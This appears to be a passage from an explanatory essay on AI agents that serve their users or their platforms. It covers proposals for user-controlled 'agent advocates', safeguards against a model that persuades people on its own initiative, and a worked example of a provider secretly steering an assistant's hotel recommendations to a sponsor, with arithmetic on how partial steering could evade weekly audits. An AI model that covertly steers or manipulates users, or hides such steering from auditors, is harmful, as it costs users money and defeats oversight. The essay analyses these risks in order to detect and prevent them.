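In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) prefer agents that the provider does not control. They expect most agents to serve the platforms that run them, because those companies already have the users and the data, and have large AI investments to recover. An agent advocate would instead act only for its user, and could run on the user's own hardware or an encrypted private server.

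They think advocates will probably need open models, because a company that supplies a closed one can change its strategy. Open models also make bias easier to detect, because the developer can't secretly alter a copy that someone has already downloaded. Testers can examine it once, and their results stay valid for as long as people use the same copy in the same way.

In the theoretical example where every provider earned the same commission, adding one adviser without a commission solved the problem. Agent advocates could serve as that adviser. But an open model isn't automatically neutral. DeepSeek's models, which anyone can download, favoured their maker in Finke and Casper's audit. A shop could also run its own copy of a widely used open advocate, predict its recommendations and exaggerate its own sales pitch to compensate, as the adviser does in Liu and Sinchaisri's model.

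Kapoor and colleagues discuss other objections. Most people may prefer the convenience of a big company's agent, as they do with chatbots now. Nobody can yet guarantee that an agent will be loyal to its user. The companies that build advocates will also need revenue and could start to steer their users, and many earlier attempts to decentralise the internet failed. Kapoor and colleagues therefore call for public funding of computing power and independent models, open technical standards, and rules that stop platforms from blocking outside agents. This long-term programme offers little protection to someone using ChatGPT today.

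### Technical limits on very persuasive models

AI safety researchers have also proposed safeguards against a model that tries to influence people on its own initiative. Before release, a company could let only a few screened employees talk to the model, always in pairs and with no power to change its systems. It could also limit the model to text and slow its replies. After release, it could keep a switch that restores the previous version within a minute.

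Another idea is to have a weaker model rephrase every answer, so that subtle manipulation in the wording gets lost. This would probably do little against the kind of persuasion that works best in experiments, which relies on supplying many facts. A faithful paraphrase would keep the facts and any bias in choosing them. Limits on length and speed weakened the AI in the study with champion debaters, but competition discourages companies from adopting such limits.

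Companies can't easily test these safeguards, because nobody has an extremely persuasive model to test them on. They could train a strong model to steer a weaker one that stands in for a person, but the strong model might learn odd phrases that confuse the weaker model and have no effect on people.

These measures assume that the company wants to contain its model. If the company itself is steering users, the measures don't protect them, because the company controls the measures.

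### If a provider secretly favours a sponsor

Suppose an AI assistant recommends one hotel chain for 20% of city trips. Its provider then signs a secret deal with the chain and adds a line to the system prompt, and the share rises to 30%. With a million bookings a month, the deal diverts 100,000 of them. If each of those customers pays $15 too much, together they lose $1.5 million a month, but no single customer loses enough to justify a lawsuit.

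An independent auditor sends the assistant 300 varied requests every week. In a sample that size, chance alone would typically move the chain's share by about 2.3 percentage points. A jump of 10 points is more than four times that, so the auditor would very probably notice it in the first week.

The provider could make the steering harder to detect. If the deal raised the chain's share by only 2 points, the auditor would need about 3,600 requests, or twelve weeks, before the expected rise was three times the typical chance variation. If the provider steered only one customer in ten, and raised the chain's share among them by 10 points, the average rise would be 1 point, and the auditor would need about 14,400 requests, or 48 weeks. A provider that left new accounts alone could escape the audit.

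| Tool | What it would reveal | How soon | Who could act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' own suspicions | Very little, because the hotel looks reasonable | Perhaps never | Users, by leaving |
| Weekly audit | A rise in the chain's share | One week to a year, or never | Journalists, rivals and regulators |
| Published system prompt | The instruction itself, if the company publishes it honestly | The same day | Anyone who reads it |
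| Yearly test by a rival | The rise, if the rival tests for sponsorship | Up to a year | The rival, by publishing the result |
| Researchers' access to conversations | Which customers the provider steered | Probably months | Regulators, using the findings |
| Duty to disclose commercial ties | The deal, if the provider obeys | Before the first booking | Users and the FTC |
| User-controlled agent | Cheaper hotels that the assistant left out | During the booking | The user |

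The audit would show that the assistant's hotel recommendations had changed, but not why. The chain might have cut its prices, or a model update might have shifted the recommendations. The auditor could check the prices and put the same requests to rival assistants. If only this provider's assistant had changed, and the hotels were no cheaper, a regulator would have good reason to demand the provider's prompts and contracts. The regulator could use these to prove the deal, which the auditor could not do from prices and test results alone. An employee who had seen the contract could expose the deal sooner than the auditor or the regulator.

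### When anyone can train a persuader

A propagandist who trains an open model won't join an agreement, publish a prompt or submit to an audit, and technical limits on Claude or ChatGPT won't affect that model.

Verifying agents' identities could help in some settings. Genasci Smith and colleagues want agents to carry credentials that show whom they act for, which company runs them and what they are allowed to do. A bank or shop could refuse to deal with an agent that had none, whatever model it ran on. A fake supporter on social media would be harder to exclude, because it can pass as human unless the site checks everyone's identity.

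An audit of ChatGPT can still catch OpenAI favouring a sponsor, even if thousands of other people have trained persuasive models. A duty of loyalty would also apply to a travel company that built its booking agent on Llama, because the duty would cover the business that runs the agent as well as the developer of the model. Open models make some testing easier, since testers can keep a copy and repeat an experiment years later.
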